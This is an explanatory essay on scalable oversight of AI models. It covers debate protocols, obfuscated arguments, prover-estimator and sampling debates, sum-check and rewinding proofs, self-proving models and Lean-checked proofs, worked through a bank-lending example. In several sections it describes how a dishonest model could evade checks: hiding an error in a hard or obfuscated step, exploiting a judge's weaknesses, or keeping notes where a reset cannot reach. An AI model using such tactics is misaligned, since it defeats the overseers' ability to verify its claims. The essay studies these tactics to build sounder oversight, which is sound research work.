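In the schedule example, follow-up questions added no evidence because the organiser couldn't tell which question would expose a conflict. A second model might be able to find that question. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite sides of a claim, so one of them gains by finding a fault and showing it to the reviewer, who acts as judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. After training, the model would answer without an opponent. A bank could also hold a debate about a single decision.

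### One line of argument

Both models see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. That model wins and the other loses.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate after the objection would have chosen Alaska. The debate should therefore continue until neither model has a reply that would change the verdict. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, and relies on each model to choose its strongest reply.

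Debate depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment. In the loan case, the bank's model might defend the claim that low income and two missed payments always lead to a refusal. The opposing model searches for an approved applicant who has both, and the reviewer runs the lending model once on any applicant it finds. If the opposing model finds none, that is evidence for the claim, but the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was.

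### Why a fast judge can settle PSPACE questions

Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast program *H* to see how much debate could achieve in principle. *H* reads the question and the statements, then outputs "yes" or "no". The *defender* argues for "yes" and the *challenger* for "no".

| Statements | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does *H* say "yes"? | P |
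| One | Is there a statement that makes *H* say "yes"? | NP |
| Two | Is there a statement such that, for every reply, *H* says "yes"? | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Polynomially many | Is there a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on? | PSPACE |

The defender makes the "there is" choices and the challenger makes the "for every" choices. If both play perfectly, the defender wins exactly when the true answer is "yes". Every PSPACE question can take the form in the last row, so a fast judge can settle any of them by running *H* once at the end.

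Counting primes shows how this works. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Suppose the defender claims 82,026. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to its total, so at least one is false. The challenger picks a half with a false count, the defender splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about whether one number is prime. The judge checks 20 additions and uses software to test that number. At 20 seconds per check, this takes seven minutes, while testing every number in the range would take 243 days.

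The challenger must do much more work, because it must identify which half has the false count. Irving and colleagues assume that both models have unlimited computing power.

### When a step is a human judgement

One model can be enough if every step is a precise computation. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of any true PSPACE claim. His method turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy* and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The verifier then evaluates the formulas at random numbers such as 312, where a false claim almost always gives the wrong value.

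This fails when a step depends on a person's judgment. If the bank's policy is to refuse "imprudent" applicants, a loan officer can judge whether a file shows imprudence, but cannot judge a file in which "true" has been replaced by 312.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore models human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that a computation can query for a "yes" or "no" answer. The officer's answer counts as correct by definition, so "imprudent" has a definite meaning.

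A proof method *relativises* if it still works when everyone can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers are. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativise, but the debate theorem does, because *H* can ask the person when it reaches a step that needs judgement. *How to Avoid Debate*, which looks for conditions under which one model is still enough, reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute regards relativisation as essential for any interactive proof used in AI safety.

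### Checking one disputed step

The judge in the prime-counting debate has to follow every round. *Cross-examination* avoids this:

1. The defender writes down the result of every step in a computation.
2. The challenger either accepts the computation or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the others.

If the defender's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. If every step is correct, no challenge can succeed.

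Adding up the applicant's 52 weekly payslips to check her annual income took over 17 minutes. In a cross-examination, the defender lists the running total after each week, and the challenger objects to the total for week 31. The reviewer then makes one check, adding that week's payslip to the total for week 30 and comparing the result with the defender's total for week 31.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits the judge has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate the challenger has named, one for the gate's claimed output and two for its inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge never needs to read more than log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

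Their main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide. If a debate has a fast judge, the defender can write out the judge's computation, and the challenger can point to an error in it. The person then checks one step instead of carrying out the whole computation. The amount the person has to read therefore grows only in proportion to log *n* for an input of *n* bits.

The converse also holds, so a judge who reads this little can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomially long advice string that may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

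No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can read fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of the input's *n* bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, which requires at least log₂ *n* reads. A judge who reads at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3. For a million-bit input, these minimums are 20 and 17 reads.

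Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their conclusion that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. If the judge's computation takes *n*³ gates, for example, the upper bound for that input is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

### What 23 bits cost a person

Bits are a poor measure of a reviewer's time. Twenty of the 23 bits only locate the disputed step, and the reviewer still has to understand it. Checking a logic gate takes seconds, but deciding whether one clause of a contract is valid may require reading the definitions in ten other clauses.

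People may also disagree about a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) handle this case with an oracle that answers at random. In their example, the defender is reviewing research on caffeine, excludes a study, and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, human raters assess the study, and the defender wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

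In the theorem, the number of ratings is constant, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation. It does depend on *K*, which limits how much a small change in the oracle's probabilities can change the final result. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol still needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A better analysis might reduce this, but the sample would still be very large because the protocol has to detect errors of one part in 600 in the estimate.

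The count of 23 bits also leaves out the transcript, which the defender must write in full so that the challenger can point to any step. The transcript takes 128 kilobytes for 2²⁰ gates and 137 gigabytes for 2⁴⁰ gates, although the judge reads only 43 bits in the larger case.

Another protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time* keeps the transcript short. The models start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to trace back, until they reach a bit of the original data. If a million gates are arranged in 20 levels, the judge reads 21 bits, and the transcript is about that long. However, the honest model must know which input to choose at every turn.

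In all these protocols, the verdict can depend on one judgement. If the challenger always finds the fault and the reviewer has at most a 2% chance of misjudging any step, no more than 2% of false claims will pass. But some steps may be much harder to judge than others, and a dishonest defender can put its error in a hard one. If loan officers consistently misread a clause about guarantors, a false argument that depends on that clause will win every time. Asking several officers won't help if they all misread it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

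### Obfuscated arguments

A challenger with limited computing power can still check every step of a fully written argument. In the 2023 protocol, this takes the honest model little more work than the computation itself, but the argument must be short enough for the defender to write out. Recursive debates such as the prime-counting one avoid this limit by expanding only the disputed part, but this gives a dishonest model a way to hide an error.

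*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that 1,005,973 is prime. The defender divides the numbers from 2 to 1,003 into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The challenger can work out that 997 is a factor, so it picks the last range and wins.

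Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Both models can run a standard test that shows with near certainty that the number isn't prime. This implies that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but the test doesn't reveal the factor, and there is no known fast way to find it. The challenger therefore has to guess which range to choose. To trace the error to a single number, it would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

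The *obfuscated-arguments problem* arises when one debater makes a long, false argument and the other can't locate the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in 2020 when people debated physics questions. The judge can't just believe a challenger who says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about any long, correct argument. Spot checks rarely distinguish the two arguments, because almost every step of the false one also passes.

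*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists good human input and a solution to this problem among the conditions for using debate to align advanced AI.

### Estimating where the error might be

In *prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, one model, the *prover*, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. This method no longer requires the honest opponent to find the flaw.

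1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small initial reward, which is larger on average if the estimator thinks its answer likely.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
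4. The protocol compares the earlier probability with what the new ones imply. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the end, a person judges one small claim, and the protocol compares that verdict with the estimator's probability.

In the example with the secret primes, the estimator can determine that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but not which one, so it gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover can't identify the range either, so it will probably choose one with no factor, where the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is only 0.01. The prover therefore earns very little, and its initial reward was also low because the estimator gave a low probability that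 the number was prime.

An honest prover needs protection too, since an estimator could doubt every part of a correct argument. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. The value of ρ depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims:

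| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| All of 3 facts must hold | 3 |
| A majority of 99 papers must support the claim, and 66 do | 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 papers must support the claim, and 50 do | 50 |
| All of 99 facts must hold | 99 |

With 66 supporting papers, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17. A single mistake would overturn it if there were only 50 supporting papers.

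The guarantee has two parts. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, then after *d* rounds of splitting its expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin. A prover can therefore match the honest payoff only by answering nearly all questions correctly. The second part holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol may reject a sound argument but still protects against false ones.

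The theorem's conditions are demanding. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five rounds requires that stability fail for at most one question in about 410,000, and the same limit applies to questions with subclaims that the prover can't answer. If each claim has ten subclaims, the formula for the estimator's size gives more than 10²² operations per bit of the question, before an unspecified constant. The estimator needs only modestly more computing power than the prover in the theoretical sense, but this bound is far too large to be practical. A trained estimator might need much less.

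Three new co-authors found an error in how the 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability and corrected it for the July 2026 version. UK AISI lists other open problems: the protocol lacks the counterarguments of ordinary debate, and an honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue.

### Random checks of sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a random check. Its protocol works for the same class of stable arguments. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the challenger shows that ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the defender loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those the conclusion depends on most, and the defender splits it in turn. After the last level, a person judges the remaining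 claim.

If the defender's claim is false, the random choice lands on a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. For example, if 66 of 99 papers are labeled supportive and the overall claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 labels must be false. One random pick then finds a false label about a quarter of the time, even if the challenger doesn't know which labels are false.

Over *d* levels, the chance of following a falsehood all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows how many debates are needed to catch a false claim with 95% probability when ρ = 4 and each claim has 99 subclaims. It assumes a person spends 20 seconds judging the end of each debate.

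| Levels | Claims in the full argument's last level | Debates needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 11 | 3 min 40 s |
| 2 | 9,801 | 47 | 15 min 40 s |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 | 1 h 4 min |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 3,067 | 17 h |

Sampling takes far fewer checks than checking the whole argument, but only the one-level argument can be checked within a limit of 30 checks. If the challenger can reliably predict the person's judgements, it could do the sampling itself and show the person only a claim that it predicts will fail.

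The protocol has two advantages over the earlier prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question, not just to an average over many. Each model's best strategy is also to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does, while the estimator in the earlier protocol may need a different strategy for each prover.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. If the claims at the last level are all different and every split has sensitivity at least ρ, the challenger and judge together need at least 0.9ρᵈ queries to be right 95% of the time.

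This makes sufficiency claims hard to verify. If the claim is that five of 20 yes-or-no features force a refusal, all 32,768 combinations of the other 15 must lead to a refusal, so ρ is 32,768. Splitting the cases in half 15 times doesn't help, because each split has ρ = 2 and the product is still 32,768. If the lending model replaces the human oracle, the bound requires about 29,500 runs of the model. A challenger can do better only if it knows something about the model's structure, such as the scorecard's table of points.

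### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns choosing the few pixels that a classifier could see. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later studies used questions about long stories. The debaters had the story and could quote from it, but the judge couldn't read it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the correct answer only half the time.

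An earlier study by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no such benefit with questions from the same collection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attributed the different results to the judging conditions. Michael's judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, and they saw none of the story, while the judges in the earlier study could read it for a short time.

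Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used only model judges but added other tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random. But it reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

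This pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from quotations, which a judge can accept as evidence without reading the whole story. A reviewer who hasn't read a 900-line ledger is in a similar position. The results are less encouraging for a reviewer who has all the documents but can't follow the reasoning. Even in the successful studies, human judges were wrong in 12% to 16% of cases. These are averages, so a debater trained to exploit a judge's weaknesses might cause more errors.

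Developers have since used a similar idea without human judges. Li and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on training models for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Their work supports debate as a training method but doesn't measure what a person can verify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether judging debates between real language models takes as little reading as the theory predicts.

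## Proofs from one model that need few human judgements

Debate depends on a second model that can find faults in the first model's argument and is rewarded for pointing them out. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that nobody can count on having two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. A verifier can check a very large computation by questioning a single untrusted model, provided that every step is precise arithmetic. The method fails when steps require human judgement, and researchers have fixed this only for certain kinds of question.

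### The sum-check protocol

A sufficiency claim is also a claim about a count. If low income and two missed payments force a refusal, the number of approved applicants with both is zero. Such claims have no known short certificate, but in 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive way to prove them, called the *sum-check protocol*.

Suppose a lending model approves an applicant with low income and two missed payments if she has a guarantor and also has either long employment or savings. Let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for these three features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In arithmetic, "*y* or *z*" becomes *y* + *z* − *yz*, so the model approves her exactly when

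*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *x*(*y* + *z* − *yz*)

equals 1. Adding up *g* over all eight combinations gives the number of approvals, which is 3. A bank that claims the two features always force a refusal is claiming that the total is 0.

Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The protocol then has one round for each feature:

1. The prover leaves *x* open and adds up *g* over the four combinations of *y* and *z*. The result is a straight line in *x*. The verifier checks that the line's values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to the claimed total.
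2. The verifier puts a random number from 0 to 100 in place of *x*. The line's value there becomes the new claimed total, and the prover justifies it in the same way with *y* left open.
3. They do the same for *z*. No sum is left after that, so the verifier computes *g* at the three random numbers and compares the result with the last claimed value.

The table shows an honest prover, who claims a total of 3, and a dishonest one, who claims 0. The verifier happens to pick 20, 7 and 50.

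| Round | Random number | Honest line | Its value | Dishonest line | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 20 | 3*x* | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | *y* = 7 | 20 + 20*y* | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | *z* = 50 | 39 − 19*z* | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier calculates *g*(20, 7, 50) = 99 and rejects the claim of 0.

No other line would have helped the dishonest prover much. Its first line has to add up to 0 and the true one adds up to 3, so the two lines differ. Different lines agree on at most one of the 101 possible numbers. Unless the verifier picks that number, the prover starts the next round with another false total to defend. Over three rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 3/101, or about 3%. With the prime 1,000,003 in place of 101, the chance is at most about 1 in 333,000.

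Thirty random trials would almost certainly miss a single approval among 32,768 possible applicants. The sum-check would still expose the false total with near certainty, because two formulas that differ for even one possible applicant also differ at almost all the other numbers the verifier might pick.

With 15 open features, 15 rounds replace 32,768 trial applications. But the prover still has to add up all the combinations, so in general no real prover could do this for 100 features. For the last step, the verifier also needs the model's formula, which a bank that keeps its model secret would not hand over.

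### From counting to larger computations

Shamir's 1992 theorem extends the method to every claim in PSPACE. Roughly, each "there is" becomes a sum and each "for every" becomes a product, and the claim is true exactly when the final number is not zero. Each product can double the highest power in the prover's formulas, which would soon become too long to send, so Shamir rewrote the claim first to avoid this.

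A fast verifier with one prover can settle only problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A program with that much memory can compute the prover's best reply to every question, and so determine whether the verifier can be convinced. The class of problems that such a verifier can settle is called IP, and IP = PSPACE.

Shamir's prover may need unlimited computing power, but in 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for provers with realistic limits. It treats the computation as a circuit and applies the sum-check one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, which can be far less than the size of the circuit. In *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, Thaler (2013) identified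 the prover's extra work as the main obstacle to practical use. For circuits with regular wiring, he reduced the prover's total work to a constant multiple of the work of running the circuit.

### Why human judgements break the proof

The verifier's last step fails if *g* includes a loan officer's opinion, because the officer can't judge a file that has numbers such as 20, 7 and 50 in place of yes or no.

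A mathematician could extend the officer's yes-or-no answers to a formula that accepts any numbers, but its value at a random point is a weighted sum of the answers for every possible file. The verifier would need all of those answers to calculate it. The last step depends on every judgement because of the same property that makes one lie spread through the whole calculation.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, studied computations that query a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. They proved that no protocol with one prover lets a verifier check all such computations with much less work than running them. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

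Suppose a model drafts a loan contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that a lawyer would find every clause valid. The verifier may ask the lawyer about 30 of them. Whatever method the verifier uses to choose, there is at least one clause it asks about no more than 3% of the time when the contract is faultless. Suppose that this clause is invalid, and the model behaves exactly as an honest one would if the clause were valid. The verifier can detect the problem only by asking the lawyer about that clause, so the bad contract passes at most three percentage points less often than a faultless one. A verifier that accepts 90% of faultless contracts and at most 5% of bad ones must ask about at least 850 clauses.

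A truthful opponent in a debate removes the difficulty by naming the invalid clause. With one prover, the verifier needs some other advantage.

### Conclusions that survive a few wrong answers

Some conclusions do not depend on every judgement being correct. *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, calls a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the answers it receives are wrong. An early wrong answer may change which questions come later, but those changes do not count as further errors.

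Suppose the model claims that an ordinary borrower could understand more than half of the contract's 1,000 clauses, when they could understand only 400. Any list of answers that supports the claim must contain at least 101 false ones. Each random check has a more than 10% chance of finding a false answer, so 29 checks are enough to keep the risk of missing them all below 5%. That is just within the budget of 30, although judging a clause may well take longer than 20 seconds.

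If a borrower could understand 490 clauses, 11 false answers would be enough to support the claim, and the reviewer would need about 270 checks for the same assurance. The reviewer can't tell in advance which kind of contract they have, so 29 checks let them be confident only that the share of understandable clauses isn't far below half.

Random checks also need a fixed list of answers. Otherwise the prover could claim a majority and then answer truthfully about whichever clauses the verifier picks. The basic protocol deals with this in three steps:

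1. The prover draws up the full list of questions and answers. Without sending it, the prover gives an interactive proof that the list leads to the claimed output. At the end of this proof the verifier asks for a few entries.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the person and compares the answers.
3. The prover uses the 2008 protocol to prove that the computation really asks those questions.

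If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover also has to send checksums of the list at the start so that it can't switch lists partway through. Another version uses cryptography to fix the list. The table gives the number of judgements, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−σ, or about 3% when σ = 5.

| Setting | Judgements needed | Which provers it resists |
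|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | σ/ε | All |
| Robust, *d* levels of dependent questions | σ*d*/ε | All |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | Those that can't break the cryptography |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | Those that can't break the cryptography |

With ε = 10%, σ = 5 and three levels of questions, the second row gives 150 judgements, ignoring constants, which is five times the illustrative budget.

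### One fatal clause

The opening example in *How to Avoid Debate* is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, and a claim like that is not robust. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and one of them lets the bank raise the interest rate without notice. The contract may be unacceptable even if the other 999 are good. A prover can hide that clause with one false answer in 1,000, so ε must be below 0.1%, which makes 1/ε larger than the number of clauses. Thirty random checks would find the clause 3% of the time.

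The paper suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless lawyer but not against a prover who lies about one clause. If five lawyers judge every clause, the prover can change the majority on one clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, and even 1,000 random checks would find at least one of the three less than half the time.

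The second case in *How to Avoid Debate* can catch a single false answer and doesn't require robustness. The oracle must be a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula with limited powers of its inputs, which gives an answer for any numbers. The prover commits to one polynomial *G* that encodes all the questions and another, *F*, that encodes all the answers, and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random number *u* and uses a single query to check that *F*(*u*) is the oracle's answer to *G*(*u*).

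This works for the same reason as the sum-check. If even one answer is false, *F* differs from the polynomial that gives the oracle's true answers. If both polynomials have degree at most 10,000 and *u* can take a billion values, the chance that they agree at *u* is at most 1 in 100,000.

Unlike a lawyer's opinion, a database can be turned into a polynomial. If each clause cites an entry in a land register, one query could confirm all 1,000 citations, provided that someone trustworthy evaluates the register's polynomial at the random point. It could not show that the clauses are fair. *How to Avoid Debate* presents this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A reviewer who replaced the lawyer with such a model would have to trust it to predict the lawyer's opinion correctly, including on the fatal clause.

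Digital signatures are another way to avoid the impossibility result. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, a study of whether such checks can keep the underlying data secret, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider an oracle that signs every answer. The prover can then show that it used only signed verdicts, and the verifier doesn't have to ask for any again. This covers the fatal clause and saves the reviewer time, but the lawyer must first judge and sign all 1,000 clauses.

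### Resetting the model and asking again

Whoever runs an AI model can save its state, ask it a question, and then restore the saved state, so the model has no memory of the question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *rewindable interactive proof*, which relies on this ability.

In an ordinary conversation, a dishonest model can adapt each reply to earlier questions. If the verifier resets the model to the same saved state before each question, its reply can depend only on that question and what happened before the save. This constrains the model as much as writing down every reply in advance would. The verifier can therefore spot-check the replies without receiving the full list or using cryptography to prevent the model from changing it.

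The list contains the claimed human answers and a record of the rest of the computation. The prover encodes both with an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many positions, so the verifier can test the record by reading a small part of it. The verifier then picks judgements from the list at random and asks the person those questions.

The method still requires robustness, but only for the particular input under review. Compared with the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate*, it has several advantages:

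- The number of judgements is proportional to 1/ε, even when questions depend on earlier answers.
- After a one-time preparation, the verifier's running time depends on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, and hardly at all on the size of the computation.
- The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the computation itself.
- The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

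The main theorem allows a false claim to pass up to a third of the time. Three independent repetitions lower this to 1/27, or just under 4%, and triple the number of judgements.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that made from 256 queries to 67 million queries to an oracle, a program that classifies handwritten digits from six pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. It ran faster than the full computation only when the computation made more than about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. A person who took 20 seconds per judgement would need about 25 minutes to make 76 judgements, but a reviewer who accepts a 5% risk would need to make far fewer.

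A second experiment used no human judgement or any other oracle. It adapted Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, to use resets. The adapted prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the original.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information where the reset doesn't reach. For example, a model that can write to an outside file could save notes about earlier questions. The verifier must also control the machine. A bank's own reviewers might, but an applicant who uses the model through the bank's website can't confirm that the bank restored the model's state.

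### Models trained to prove their answers

The protocols above guarantee that an honest prover can convince the verifier, but a language model might know the right answer and still fail to produce a valid proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier, a program written by people. A person proves this program sound before training starts, whereas the small verifier in OpenAI's prover-verifier games was a trained model with no proof of soundness.

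The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 1,071 and 462 the answer is 21, and the proof is the pair of numbers −3 and 7, because

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor would divide the left side of the equation, so it would also divide 21 and could not be larger than 21. A reviewer with a calculator could do the three checks in a minute, and no false answer can pass them.

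Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates proofs the verifier has accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it writes its own proofs and learns only from those the verifier accepts. *Annotated* transcript learning adds some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the two numbers in the proof. The table shows the results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

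| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with verifier feedback needs no example proofs, but it took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for training on annotated transcripts. The models trained on the transcripts also proved answers that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples showed, so they had not just learned to copy those steps.

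A rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, and about 97% of those were correct. Even for the best model, roughly two-thirds of the rejected answers were correct.

Soundness holds for every input, but the ability to prove true answers holds only on average over inputs like those in training. A bank's model that averages 96% could fail for 40 applicants in 1,000, all of them self-employed. The verifier would still never accept a false claim about these applicants, but they would always have to wait for a person to review their case.

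Amit and colleagues regard *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their verifier-feedback method. However, the checker in that training often compares the model's answer with a stored correct one, which a user with a new question doesn't have. A self-proving model can be checked on new questions, but Amit and colleagues' methods require a separate model and a sound verifier for each task. A bank could write such a verifier for its rule on income, missed payments and guarantors, but not for a policy of refusing "imprudent" applicants.

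## Proofs checked by a program and what is left for the person

Amit and colleagues need a new verifier for each task. A *proof assistant* is a single verifier for any claim written in its formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author defines the terms, states the claim and writes a proof. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. The kernel checks every proof in the same way, whether the author is a mathematician, a student or an untrustworthy AI model.

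A longer proof then takes the computer more time to check but adds no work for the person. The person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should, and whether the proof assumes anything without proof. Lean has a keyword, *sorry*, that stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile. An author can also add axioms, or use the command *native_decide*, which relies on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check.

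Software can search for all of these. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs. An outside company, noze, reported in a blog post, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, that the ten main files contained no *sorry* or *native_decide* and used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The release also let readers recheck the proofs with a second, independent kernel, which guards against a bug in the first. The files named 12 main results, so a reader comparing the formal claims with the announced ones had 12 statements to read.

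### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Suppose a bank claims that its scorecard refuses everyone with low income and two missed payments. This is false, because five years in the same job raises such an applicant's score to 65, which is enough for approval. The bank nevertheless publishes a Lean proof of this statement:

*For every valid application with income below 20 and at least two missed payments, the model refuses.*

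The author meant thousands of euros, but the application form records income in euros, and a valid form must state at least €1,000. No valid application has an income below 20, so the statement has no exceptions and is true. The proof takes a line or two. Lean would also accept a proof that the model *approves* every such applicant.

A reviewer could catch this mistake by checking the units, or by asking for one valid application that meets the conditions. The second check can be applied to any claim about everyone in a group, but it only detects when the group is empty. If the bank left out the guarantor clause when it formalised its lending policy, the check would pass because plenty of applicants would meet the conditions, but the proof would be about the wrong policy.

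The statement may be one line long, but its meaning depends on the definitions behind it, such as "valid application", "model" and "refuses". If each definition takes one check, a reviewer limited to 30 checks can handle a statement that rests on up to 30 short definitions. Statements in advanced mathematics often rest on far more, although many come from shared libraries that other people have already examined.

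### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians faced the problem of unreadable proofs long before language models. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the proof to checking well over a thousand configurations, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Traditional proofs are *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through the whole argument and see that it is correct. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose results turn out to be so reliable that mathematicians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought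 an appeal to a computer has the same form, although there is good evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to verify it, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof. This answers the question of what counts as a proof, but a valid proof still doesn't help a reviewer who has no way to verify it.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, covering both the cases previously checked by computer and the parts people had checked by hand. Belief in the theorem still depends on a machine, as Tymoczko argued it did, but people now have to trust Coq's general-purpose kernel, which many other projects also test, instead of programs written for this one proof.

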